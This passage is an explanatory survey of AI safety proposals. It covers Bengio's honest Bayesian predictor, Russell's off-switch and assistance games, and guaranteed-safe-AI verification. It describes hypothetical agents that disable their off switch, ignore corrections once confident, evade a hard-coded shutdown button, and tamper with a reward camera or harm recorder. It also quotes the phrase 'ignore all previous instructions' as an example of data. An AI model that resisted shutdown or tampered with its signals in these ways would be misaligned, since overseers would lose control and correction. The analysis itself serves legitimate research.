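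Developers would label each record in the predictor's dataset as either an established fact or something that somebody said. For example, the dataset would record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ claimed in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. Whether the Earth really does so would be a separate, hidden variable, and the predictor would have to estimate its probability from all the evidence. The predictor is meant to explain what people write instead of imitating them. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* adds that a phrase such as "ignore all previous instructions" would enter the system only as a record that someone wrote those words. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for this labeling but don't provide an algorithm for it. Their predictor would not start from an existing language model.

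The other change is consequence-invariant training, which never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. LawZero imagines a footballer who plays for Brazil, predicts that Brazil will lose, and then throws the game. The prediction is accurate only because the player could influence the result. To avoid this incentive, developers would train the predictor on a fixed dataset. They would also avoid choosing between versions by checking whose forecasts came true after release, since that might favor forecasts that change events. The predictor would still learn to forecast the consequences of actions, including the release of its own answers.

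The formal definition uses symmetry. If two futures are equally probable under the prior, swapping their labels should leave training unchanged except for the swap. Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact Bayesian posterior has this symmetry. They illustrate it with a point that moves left or right at random, where the released forecast influences each step. A predictor with the symmetry can't steer the point toward a spot on the right from both sides, because it would have to pull equally toward the mirror-image spot on the left. It could still steer the point toward the center. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is hard to test from a system's outward behavior and leave open how much protection it provides in richer settings.

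The predictor also checks whether its answers could cause harm before releasing them. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. It then estimates a 30% chance that giving the user this figure would cause harm, compares that with the chance of harm if it gives no answer, and withholds the figure.

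This check uses the predictor's ordinary probability of harm, which averages over theories. Using the most cautious plausible theory instead would add protection against a prior that makes danger seem improbable.

### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

Training depends on chance, including the network's random starting weights and the order of its training data. Theorem 5.26 in the paper bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. Designers first choose a harmful event and a limit on added risk. A predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of the event by more than this limit, compared with never answering.

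The authors group predictors into bands by loss, a measure of how far their answers are from the exact posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training. C_bad is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. Then, at any step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The proof bounds the dangerous share in each band. After some training, that share is at most C_bad times the share at the start, which is at most R_shell. An average over the bands can't exceed a limit that holds in each of them.

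Some invented figures show when the bound is useful:

| Largest dangerous share before training (R_shell) | Most that training multiplies it (C_bad) | Bound on the probability of a dangerous predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−12 | 1,000 | 10^−9 |
| 10^−12 | 10^12 | 1 |
| 10^−4 | 10 | 0.001 |
| 10^−4 | 10,000 | 1 |

A bound of 1 is vacuous, since every probability meets it. The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite, so it can hold even for a training process that produces a dangerous predictor every time, with C_bad large enough to cancel R_shell. Any reassurance therefore depends on the values of C_bad and R_shell, and Bengio and colleagues state that neither is directly computable in practice.

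They argue that R_shell should be tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 initially healthy users. If harming each user takes 100 wrong safety judgments, the guardrail has to make 10,000 errors, all in the same direction. If 1% of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

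This figure is meant only as an illustration. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but the figure is very sensitive to that assumption. Suppose one predictor in 10,000 has a single flaw that makes it underrate gradual psychological harm. Its 10,000 errors then all occur together, and the share of dangerous predictors is at least 10^−4.

An appendix to the paper gives a version of the bound that allows for such correlations. In this version, the share of dangerous predictors shrinks like e^(−dΨ), where d is roughly the number of ways predictors in a band can differ and Ψ measures how quickly dangerous ones thin out as d grows. Other terms account for the number of ways to cause the harm and for any tendency of the starting weights or training to favor dangerous predictors. If d is a million and Ψ is 0.001, the main factor is e^−1,000, and almost nothing could offset it. If Ψ is 0.000001,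 the factor is e^−1, or about 37%. According to the paper, the exponent can collapse if the harmful errors lie in directions where large changes to the predictor barely affect its loss.

Training might find dangerous predictors even if they are rare at the start. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that predictors with goals occupy an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* criticizes similar reasoning when others use it to predict that AI systems will scheme. Networks that merely memorize their training data can do almost anything on new data, so by a simple count they outnumber networks that generalize, yet training still finds the ones that generalize.

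That objection also applies when the count favors safety. Sorting predictors by loss doesn't answer it, because a network that memorizes and one that generalizes can fit the training data equally well. R_shell uses the probability that initialization produces each predictor, so it isn't a simple count, but the argument that it is small does rely on counting.

Bengio and colleagues offer a better answer, consequence-invariance. Training favors networks that generalize for reasons connected with how they fit the data, and the proposed training signal doesn't favor predictors that cause a particular harm. Training would concentrate on such predictors only if causing that harm happened to correlate with something training does respond to. This is a good reason to expect C_bad to be much smaller than it would be if developers rewarded outcomes, but it doesn't give a numerical estimate.

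### The assumptions behind the safety case

The full argument needs more than the bound.

| Assumption | What it requires | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Realizable class | At least one causal model in the class is correct | Accuracy |
| Informative data | As the dataset grows, it reveals as much about the causal model as all observable facts could | Accuracy |
| Neutral prior | Nobody has designed the prior, or selected the data, to steer events | An honest training target |
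| Adequate posterior on hazards | A guardrail using the exact posterior keeps the added risk of the whole deployment within the limit | Safety of the ideal predictor |
| Limited enrichment | Training does not greatly multiply the dangerous share in any loss band | A useful bound on dangerous predictors |

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, challenges the requirement for informative data on the grounds that nobody can deduce the correct causal model from correlations without causal assumptions or actions. The proposal's dataset can partly address this because it can include medical studies and other experiments that humans carried out. Separate software could also gather information for the predictor. But where nobody has done the relevant experiment, the data may leave the causal question open. The formal requirement also concerns an endlessly growing dataset, while any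 real training run uses a finite one.

The guardrail's adequacy is a separate assumption because small risks accumulate. In the exploding bandit, even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths when its threshold was 10%, since a 10% risk at each of 25 steps makes an explosion about 93% likely. Similarly, if a thousand answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the increases add up, the total increase is 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues state that anyone deploying the system would have to show how the limit on each answer relates to the limit on the whole deployment.

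### Safe according to the posterior

The definition of a dangerous predictor uses the probability of harm under the exact posterior. If the posterior underestimates a hazard, a predictor that causes real harm can count as safe. For example, the valve agent with a prior of 0.01 caused 60 accidents when its posterior predicted one or two.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't settle whether the data contain enough information to assess the relevant hazards. Their argument also doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes that result from too little data or computing power. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions and offers no absolute guarantee.

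Proponents of the honest Bayesian predictor answer the worry that the true theory might be missing by pointing to how expressive their hypothesis class is. It contains causal models written in natural language, mathematics and computer code of unlimited length, so it should be able to express every known scientific model. This makes realizability, the assumption that the class contains the true theory, much more plausible than it is for an agent with a short list of hypotheses, such as "safe" and "dangerous." A correct model, if one exists in the class, also has a prior above zero. But the prior exponentially favors shorter descriptions, so a long, correct model may start with a minute probability. A network with limited computing power may also fail to find or represent a model that the language could express.

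The authors answer the worry that an approximate predictor will make mistakes by saying that their theorem concerns hidden goals. A predictor pursuing a harmful goal would have to make many errors that fit together, and random mistakes rarely do. If C_bad and R_shell are small, training is unlikely to produce a guardrail that systematically misleads its users about danger. This result is valuable, and developers of current AI systems have nothing comparable.

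But the reply covers only differences between the predictor and the exact posterior. Errors in the posterior itself are already consistent with one another. The valve agent with the 0.01 prior had no hidden goal, but it made the same mistake at every plant where it opened a valve because every decision relied on the same prior. A predictor that matched such a posterior would have zero loss and would repeat the posterior's mistakes.

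Bengio and colleagues reply that an honest posterior represents uncertainty about a hazard, so the guardrail can take it into account. This works when the posterior gives the hazard enough probability to affect the guardrail's decision, but if that probability is very low, the guardrail allows the action. A guardrail that used the most cautious plausible theory might still block it, but its designer would have to choose α without knowing the prior probability of the true theory.

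The paper offers a simpler result for readers who doubt that training leaves the dangerous share small. With unlimited computing power, the predictor approaches the exact posterior, and its guarded deployment becomes as safe as one that uses the posterior directly. This result doesn't need limited enrichment, but it doesn't cover the imperfect predictors that training produces along the way. It still requires the predictor to be accurate and the posterior's guardrail to be adequate over the whole deployment, which the paper calls the "irreducible burden" of its argument. More computing power can bring the predictor closer to the posterior, but improving the posterior itself requires better data, a better prior or a better set of hypotheses.

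## The case for agents uncertain about their objective

The honest predictor is meant to be safe because it has no goals to pursue. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and his colleagues Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel have instead proposed an agent that pursues whatever people want but isn't sure what that is. Someone reaching for its off switch is evidence that it has misjudged what they want, so an agent that handles evidence coherently has a reason to let them switch it off.

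An agent with a fixed objective usually has an incentive to resist shutdown, because being shut down would stop it from achieving almost any goal. Russell's example is a machine told to fetch coffee, which it can't do once it has been switched off.

The group models the situation as an assistance game, where a human and an AI system receive the same payoff based on the human's preferences. The human knows those preferences, but the AI has to infer them from what the human says and does. To do so, it needs an observation model, meaning assumptions about how people's choices relate to what they want.

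### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a simple case in which a robot is considering an action whose utility to a human is U. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human, which amounts to disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by proposing the action and letting the human either approve it or switch the robot off.

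If the robot acts at once, its expected utility is E[U], the average of U over the robot's probabilities. If it defers to a rational human, the human approves when U is positive and otherwise switches it off, so the payoff is whichever is larger, U or 0. The robot's incentive to defer is the difference between deferring and the better of its other two options:

incentive to defer = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

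This incentive is never negative, because max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0 whatever U turns out to be, so its average is at least as large as both the average of U and 0. The incentive is strictly positive if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

For example, suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off yields 0. Deferring yields 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm. The incentive to defer is therefore 6 − 2 = 4.

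Deference can make up for several kinds of fault in an agent's other inputs. Suppose the valve agents from the first section can ask an operator who knows whether the plant is dangerous. After a clean report, the agent with the 0.01 prior expects +0.80 from opening the valve and almost +1 from asking, so it asks. The agent that trusts inspectors too much and the agent that scores an accident at only −5 also ask. Over a thousand plants, these three agents would each open the valves at the 700 safe plants and cause no accidents. The agent with no hypothesis of danger expects exactly +1 whether it asks or not, so if asking lowered its score even slightly, it would open the valve without asking.

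This incentive requires more than uncertainty. The agent must be able to learn more about its objective, because otherwise it behaves exactly as if it had a single objective, the average of the possible ones. It must also believe that the human's decision depends on U. If it treats the off switch as something that might trigger at random, waiting is never better than the best of its other options.

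### When the human makes mistakes

People sometimes approve harmful actions and reject good ones. If the human in the example errs at rate e, deferring yields

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

Acting at once still yields 2, so the robot defers when e is below 0.4. As its confidence goes up, it tolerates fewer mistakes.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring | Defers when e is below |
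|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 − 10e | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 − 10e | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 0.01 |

With equal stakes on both sides, the robot defers exactly when it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is, because only then would a rejection change its mind. If the robot is 95% confident that an action is good, a rejection from someone who errs 10% of the time would lower its confidence to about 68%. The robot would still think the action was good, so it has no reason to give the human a veto.

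*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the calculation to any beliefs about U and to error rates that differ between good and bad actions. Hadfield-Menell and his coauthors had used a bell curve for the robot's beliefs and assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They point out that deference isn't always desirable, since a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

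In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the true uncertainty in its evidence, so a designer can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. More doubt strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced the value it produced, especially when it had many actions to choose from. They conclude that too much doubt will make an agent ineffective, though an overconfident agent will be hard to correct.

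Even a very small rate of user error can be enough to stop an agent from deferring. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) considers an AI assistant that might book a hotel for its user. The assistant thinks the booking's utility is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90, so it is 90% sure that the user wants the hotel. Booking at once has an expected utility of 40, and deferring to a user who always answers correctly has an expected utility of 40.5. If the user's answer is misleading with probability ε, deferring yields 40.5 − 41ε, so the assistant books without asking once ε is above about 1.2%.

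The assistant still gains nothing by deciding in advance to ignore the user's answer. A theorem I. J. Good published in 1967 shows that free information never lowers a coherent agent's expected utility. But deferring requires the assistant to obey the answer as well as hear it. At an error rate of 2%, the assistant would be willing to hear the answer but would book the hotel regardless.

Good's theorem assumes the agent is certain that it will update by conditioning and then maximize expected utility. But exact conditioning is computationally intractable in general, and a sensible agent might doubt that its software will always work. Neth notes that it can be rational for an agent with such doubts to refuse free information. Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes can also refuse it, because the information might mislead them. So the proof of deference assumes that the agent is coherent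 and that it is certain it will remain so.

Neth's main complaint is that the robot's deference can depend on its prior. If the human is perfectly reliable, almost any prior leads to deference, but if the human is fallible, a robot with a strange prior may confidently ignore the person trying to correct it. Russell and his colleagues wanted to avoid having to specify human preferences correctly, but a good prior over those preferences may be as hard to write down as the preferences themselves.

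### Deference fades as the agent learns

An agent will ask less often as it learns what people want. Suppose the robot that is 60% confident believes the human errs 10% of the time. If it asks and the human approves, its confidence rises to about 93%. When it then faces an identical choice, a second answer could at worst return its confidence to 60%, and it would still prefer to act, so it stops asking after a single approval.

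If the robot's model of the human is right, little is lost. But suppose the human read only the first line of the request and approved it without thinking. The approval carried no information, so the true probability that the action is good is still 60%. Acting alone yields 2 on average, while a careful human with a 10% error rate would have raised the average to 5. The robot updated correctly given its assumptions, but a wrong assumption about the human made it overconfident.

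*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models this over many rounds. In each round, a human gives an order, and the robot infers the human's preferences from all the orders so far. It then takes the action that seems best, even if the human ordered a different one. If the human is ever irrational, the ideal robot outperforms one that always obeys, but only because it sometimes disobeys. In the long run, it follows an order only when the order is optimal.

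The robot describes each action by a list of features and assumes the human's preferences depend on them. Milli and colleagues ran simulations with ten actions per round, giving some robots irrelevant extra features and leaving features out for others. The robots with extra features were more obedient than they needed to be but still did better than a blindly obedient robot. Those with missing features were less obedient than they should have been, and some did worse than if they had followed orders.

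Suppose a delivery drone can model its owner's preferences about speed and battery use, but not about noise. Its owner keeps ordering it to take a slower route to avoid waking the neighbors. No combination of preferences about speed and battery use explains these orders, so the drone treats them as mistakes.

Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey for an initial period, such as the first ten orders, while it checks whether each order on its own fits its model. If many don't, the robot continues to obey. This improved the results for robots with missing features and did little harm when the features were right. The check relies on a simpler way of estimating preferences, which ignores the prior and almost always leads the robot to accept the first order. Milli and colleagues don't have an equivalent check for the ideal Bayesian robot.

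### Errors outside the agent's uncertainty

An agent can be uncertain about some parts of its objective and wrong about others. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example with a programming error. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the framework behind the off-switch game. In the example, a safe action is worth 1 to a human, and a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The agent doesn't know which value applies but can learn from the human's orders. There is also a 10% chance that its programmers made a sign error, which turns the −50 into +54.

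A faulty agent compares 1 with either 2 or 54, so it takes the risky action whatever it learns. In 5% of all cases, the human loses 50 as a result, which averages to a loss of 2.5 across all cases. The human can never gain more than 2, so the arrangement has a negative expected value. A shutdown button doesn't help, because the agent expects the risky action to be good under every hypothesis it has and so has no reason to obey.

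Hard-coding the shutdown command helps. The human can order the safe action and then a shutdown. A working agent takes the safe action and earns 1, while a faulty agent takes the risky path, reaches the point where the button works, and shuts down, earning 0. The expected value is 0.9. But if the faulty agent can find a path that avoids the button, it will take that path, and the expected loss returns.

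Carey also considers rewarding the agent for shutting down. A large enough reward makes the faulty agent stop, but it makes the working agent stop too, so nobody benefits. A reward that exactly offsets what the agent would lose by shutting down makes it indifferent to whether the button is pressed. It might then disable the button for a trivial benefit, such as reusing its parts.

The proofs of deference assume that the agent has the right prior and form of reward function, and Carey's faulty agent does not. Carey argues that developers should aim for an agent that obeys a shutdown command as long as one small, verified module works. This is much less demanding than requiring an entire prior and reward function to be free of errors, and people need an off switch most when other precautions have failed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list the effects of a misspecified model as a question for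 future work.

### Fully updated deference

Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call their main objection to the proposal the problem of fully updated deference. An uncertain agent allows correction because it can learn from people, so once it has learned everything it can, it has no further reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it may resist shutdown now so that it can finish learning and act later.

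Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favorite color. It is unsure what that color is, so it has a reason to listen when people talk about colors. But its hypotheses don't include the possibility that people don't want the paperclips, so it won't learn this from their protests.

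Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. In their game, the robot can learn about U only from whether the human presses the switch. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, consult them and then decide. In the earlier example, deferring to a human with a 10% error rate is worth 5. If the robot believes it could investigate and decide for itself with a 5% error rate, disabling the switch and doing so is worth 5.5.

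Defenders of assistance games reply that the robot may be right. If its error rate is 5%, the human is better off when it investigates. An agent whose prior includes the truth and who understands how people behave resists shutdown only when it expects this to help them. On this view, the problem is a bad prior or a bad model of people, and it is harmless in itself for the agent to eventually stop asking.

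This reply is correct, but it means that uncertainty offers much less protection than it seemed to. If the robot's true error rate is 50%, investigating alone is worth 1 to the human instead of 5. The robot makes the same choice in both cases because it relies on its own estimate of 5%. Its willingness to be corrected is therefore not a safeguard against errors in the model that produces that estimate.

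Full updating may also be a long way off. Until then, an agent that knows it still has a lot to learn from people has an incentive to accept correction, and researchers might use that time to improve its model of human preferences. So the disagreement is partly about whether researchers could improve that model as fast as the agent's abilities grow.

### What the AI knows and the human doesn't

A correct model doesn't guarantee deference either. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows. In their main example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether its code is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely,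 and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell which code it has. A user with version 1.0 expects −1 from approving and says no. A user with version 2.0 expects +2 and says yes. Overall, the expected payoff is 1.

The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The expected payoff is then (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4, or 7/4. Part of the gain comes because a user who understands the policy can infer that any code the assistant asks about is modern. No other pair of policies does as well. The best policy therefore sometimes requires the assistant to act without asking, even though it shares the user's objective exactly and the user is perfectly rational.

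If the assistant could tell the user everything it knew, the user could make every decision, and the payoff would rise to 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information, giving the AI less, or letting them exchange a limited amount can each make the AI defer less often. More information or communication never lowers the best achievable payoff, but it can allow better strategies that rely on the AI acting alone.

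In this example, the user benefits when the assistant doesn't ask. But a misaligned assistant could also skip the question, and the user, who lacks the assistant's information, may not be able to tell which kind of assistant they are supervising.

### Rewarding deference directly

Several researchers have tried to make deference depend less on what an agent believes about people. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five separate utility functions. In order of priority, they reward it for deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task.

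In the proof for a single decision, the agent gets +1 on the deference scale for waiting and −1 for acting alone or switching itself off. The designer weights this difference so heavily that it outweighs everything the agent could gain from lying, causing side effects and doing the task. Bypassing the human is therefore never the better choice, however confident the agent is about the task, whereas in the off-switch game a confidence of 0.95 could end deference. The result also holds in Garber's version of the game, whatever each side knows.

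Good behavior then depends more on human supervision. Nayebi proves that corrigibility, an agent's willingness to accept correction and shutdown, doesn't imply that the agent benefits people. A corrigible agent can do harm if people approve harmful actions. To prove a net benefit, he assumes that the human switches the agent off whenever the human's evidence suggests that this would be better. People also have to answer every time the agent asks, which reduces the value of automation.

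A real agent would have to learn these utility functions. For a single decision, Nayebi proves that

probability of a safety failure ≤ C × (planning error + 4 × model error)

where C depends on the gaps between the weights. If C is 3, the planning error is 0.002 and the model error is 0.002, the bound is 3%. But the model error here is the largest difference between the learned and true utilities in any possible situation. An agent that judges ordinary cases almost perfectly could misjudge one unusual case badly enough to make the bound useless. Nayebi extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create copies of themselves, and describes the remaining challenge as one of data coverage and generalization.

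In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) try to design the interaction so that the agent gains from autonomy only when its autonomy doesn't hurt the human. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the human chooses whether to trust or oversee it. Overman and Bayati assume that a single function captures how either side's payoff changes when that side changes its own policy. With a further assumption about the burden of asking, they prove that any increase in autonomy that benefits the agent can't make the human worse off.

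In tests of the idea, an AI agent used software tools for tasks in which careless actions could cause harm, such as giving the wrong guests access to a smart lock. Two language models, one playing the agent and the other the overseer, learned to coordinate and committed fewer safety violations. This is encouraging evidence that the method can work in practice, though a trained model stood in for the human. The guarantee requires the designer to set the costs and penalties correctly. The overseer also has no way to stop an agent that chooses not to ask.

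Another approach drops completeness, one of the usual requirements of coherence. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Thornley's proposal to deliberately design an agent with preferential gaps, so that it would be neutral between longer and shorter runs of activity. Such an agent would have no preference about when it is shut down, so it wouldn't need to be uncertain about its objective.

### Can data identify the objective?

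A wrong prior has been the main obstacle so far, and when the prior is about objectives, even extensive observation may not correct it. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that any behavior is compatible with many combinations of an objective and a way of choosing. Someone who always picks the best option by one standard behaves exactly like someone who always picks the worst option by the opposite standard. Both also behave like someone with no preferences who follows a fixed habit.

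The formula that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use for fallible humans shows how this works. The chance that a person approves an action with utility U is

chance of approval = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U/β))

where β measures how noisy the person's choices are. Normally β is positive, but a negative β describes someone who tends to choose badly.

| Utility of the action (U) | Noise (β) | Chance of approval | What it would mean |
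|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 5 | 88% | The person wants it a lot but chooses noisily |
| +2 | 1 | 88% | The person wants it a little and chooses more precisely |
| −10 | −5 | 88% | The person is better off without it but usually chooses it |

Only the ratio U/β affects behavior, so no number of approvals can distinguish these explanations. The difference between the first two rows is often harmless. Milli and colleagues show that a robot using their simpler estimation method takes the same actions whichever positive β it assumes, though an ideal Bayesian robot may not. The third row is dangerous because it reverses what the robot should do. If the robot's prior odds between +10 and −10 are 99 to 1, they stay at 99 to 1 however many approvals it observes.

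Many people choose the opposite of what they want in particular areas of life, though few do so consistently. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, gives the example of someone who would rather be free of an addiction but rewards an AI system for feeding it. Dragan, a coauthor of *The Off-Switch Game*, still thinks AI systems should remain uncertain about what people want, because this stops them from drawing firm conclusions from accidental patterns. For instance, someone who approves of a few answers with emojis may not want emojis everywhere. But she says that if feedback is systematically biased, "you'll infer very bad, wrong things anyways."

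Armstrong and Mindermann also found that a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because the bad explanations can be about as simple as the good ones. Adding just two minus signs turns "chooses the best option" into "chooses the worst option by the opposite standard." They concluded that observers need assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that these can't come from behavior alone.

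In 2023, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied the more practical question of how wrong a model of human choice can be before it leads to the wrong objective. They analyzed the standard models in inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers rewards from behavior. In the model of noisy choice, a wrong noise level doesn't lead to the wrong objective, which agrees with the result from Milli and colleagues. But in the standard models, errors about how much people discount the future or about what their actions lead to can produce the wrong objective.

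Suppose someone values one gift at 10 and another at 15, and halves the value of anything that comes a year later. Offered the first gift now or the second in a year, they compare 10 with 7.5 and take the first. An observer who assumes that they care equally about both years will conclude that they value the first gift more. If both gifts later become available at once, the observer will choose the wrong one. Repeating the original offer would only strengthen the mistaken conclusion. (How Bayesian agents behave in general when their hypotheses exclude the truth is a question for a later section.)

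### Harm and the record of harm

A similar ambiguity arises when an agent receives its objective as a signal. In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne described an agent whose reward depends on a number that a box displays and a camera reads. In the agent's past experience, the displayed number and the camera's reading always matched, so either could explain its rewards. If the agent concludes that the camera's reading determines its reward, it can get the maximum reward by holding a piece of paper with a high number in front of the lens.

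They argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably test the two explanations and, once it found that the paper worked, take control of the signal. The agent would correctly learn how its reward is produced. The mistake is using the reward as a stand-in for what people wanted.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* applies this reasoning to the guardrail that blocks actions when the most cautious plausible theory predicts too much harm. The guardrail learns about harm from records. One theory takes the harm variable to mean that harm occurred, and another takes it to mean that harm was recorded. While the recorder works, both theories give every observation the same probability, so no amount of data shifts their odds from the prior.

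Suppose those odds are 99 to 1 in favor of actual harm. After a million accurate records, they are still 99 to 1. Then the recorder breaks and shows no harm when a harmful event occurs. If this reading had a probability of 1% under the theory of actual harm and 99% under the theory of recorded harm, the odds drop to 1 to 1. Another reading like it makes them 1 to 99, because the only data that distinguish the theories favor the wrong one.

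The cautious guardrail offers some protection. If its cutoff is low enough, it probably keeps both theories in its set while the recorder works. If tampering with the recorder also counts as harm under the theory of actual harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. The protection depends on blocking that attempt, because once the recorder has been tampered with, the guardrail may drop the correct theory from its set based on the evidence it then receives.

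### Assumptions that restore identification

Developers can resolve these ambiguities by making further assumptions.

| What the data leave open | An assumption that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Whether people want what they choose | They choose correctly more often than not, even in the area in question |
| How strongly they want it | Their noise level is known, or the utility of some reference outcome is |
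| Whether they dislike a later reward or are just impatient | Their discount rate is known |
| Whether the signal means harm or recorded harm | Some labels describe actual harm even when the recorder fails |

An agent can learn very well from human judgments if its assumptions are right. Suppose a human judges the same action ten times and errs 10% of the time, with each mistake independent of the others. Each approval multiplies the odds that the action is good by 9, and each rejection divides them by 9, so seven approvals and three rejections multiply the odds by 9^4, or 6,561. Milli and colleagues' ideal robot eventually learns the correct preferences if its prior gives them a positive probability and its model of the human is accurate.

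Developers can check some of these assumptions by measuring how often people err on questions with known answers, or by comparing hasty judgments with careful ones. These checks help only if people make similar mistakes on questions whose answers nobody knows. A person who judges simple software changes with 95% accuracy may do much worse on a change that an AI system has designed to look good. Collecting more judgments also adds little when they all rest on the same misunderstanding.

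The harm variable is harder to settle. Developers could disable the recorder in a safe test, have an auditor examine what happened and give the agent the auditor's label. That label would count against the theory that harm means whatever the recorder shows, but it would perfectly fit the theory that harm means whatever the auditor reports. A second auditor would raise the same problem, since every label reaches the agent through some channel that could fail. To rule out all such theories, developers would have to build the agent's prior or hypothesis class to favor theories in which the variable means actual harm, and accurate labels alone can't show whether they have succeeded.

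## The case for proving safety against an explicit world model

An agent that learns what people want relies on assumptions in its prior and its model of human behavior, where outsiders can't easily inspect them. Another approach is to write the assumptions down separately from the AI system, then prove that the system's actions are safe if those assumptions hold. This family of approaches takes its name from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose 17 authors include Bengio and Russell.

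Guaranteed safe AI has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the system, or one of its outputs, and produces a certificate that it meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate can be a proof that a violation never happens or an upper limit on its probability.

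The world model is necessary because most harm happens outside the computer. Without one, a verifier can check that a command to a valve has the right format, but not what the command will do to the plant.

Suppose the specification requires the pressure in a tank to stay below 10 bar. A gauge shows that the pressure is between 5 and 6 bar, and according to the world model, opening the valve adds between 1 and 3 bar. The pressure can then reach at most 9 bar, so the verifier certifies the action. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI system chose the action or whether its beliefs are coherent. But if a corroded regulator lets in 5 bar, the tank can reach 11 bar, even though the proof contains no mistake.

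The certificate is closer to a behavior guarantee than a coherence proof is, because it concerns the effects of actions, but it guarantees behavior only if the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues include this condition in their definition. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, should overestimate the range of possibilities.

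### Levels of rigor

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Component | Lowest level | Levels in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, so assumptions stay implicit in the training data | 1: a trained black-box simulator; 2: machine-learned causal models that people can test against known science; 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited; 4: models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | No model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
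| Safety specification (0–7) | None | 1: human judges; 2: written rules that a black-box AI interprets; 3: formal rules for a few simple properties; 4: formal logic with neural networks standing for some human concepts; 5: AI-written parts that humans audit; 6: comprehensive formal rules written by hand | Everything people might want in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 1–5: increasingly thorough tests; 6–7: methods that would eventually cover every case; 8: methods with a known rate of coverage; 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure | A sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read |

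A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. For a formal proof, level 9 is enough, because people only have to trust the program that checks the proof, not read the proof themselves. That program can be a few hundred lines long.

A high level for one component doesn't make up for a low level elsewhere. For example, a flawless proof about a black-box simulator inherits every error in the simulator. Designers can mix levels within one system, with strict models of its sensors and looser ones of the people around it. Bengio's method of learning theories from data would produce a world model at level 2, or level 4 if the model passed further checks.

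### When the model might be wrong

A world model can include uncertainty about itself. One way is to give probabilities to several models, as a Bayesian agent does. Another is to list what might happen, without probabilities, and require the verifier to check every case. The tank model uses this second method when it allows any increase between 1 and 3 bar. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend it for human behavior, since they doubt anyone could build a model of people that is both accurate and understandable. A model of a street could let a pedestrian walk in any direction, and a car's plan would have to be safe whichever way the pedestrian goes.

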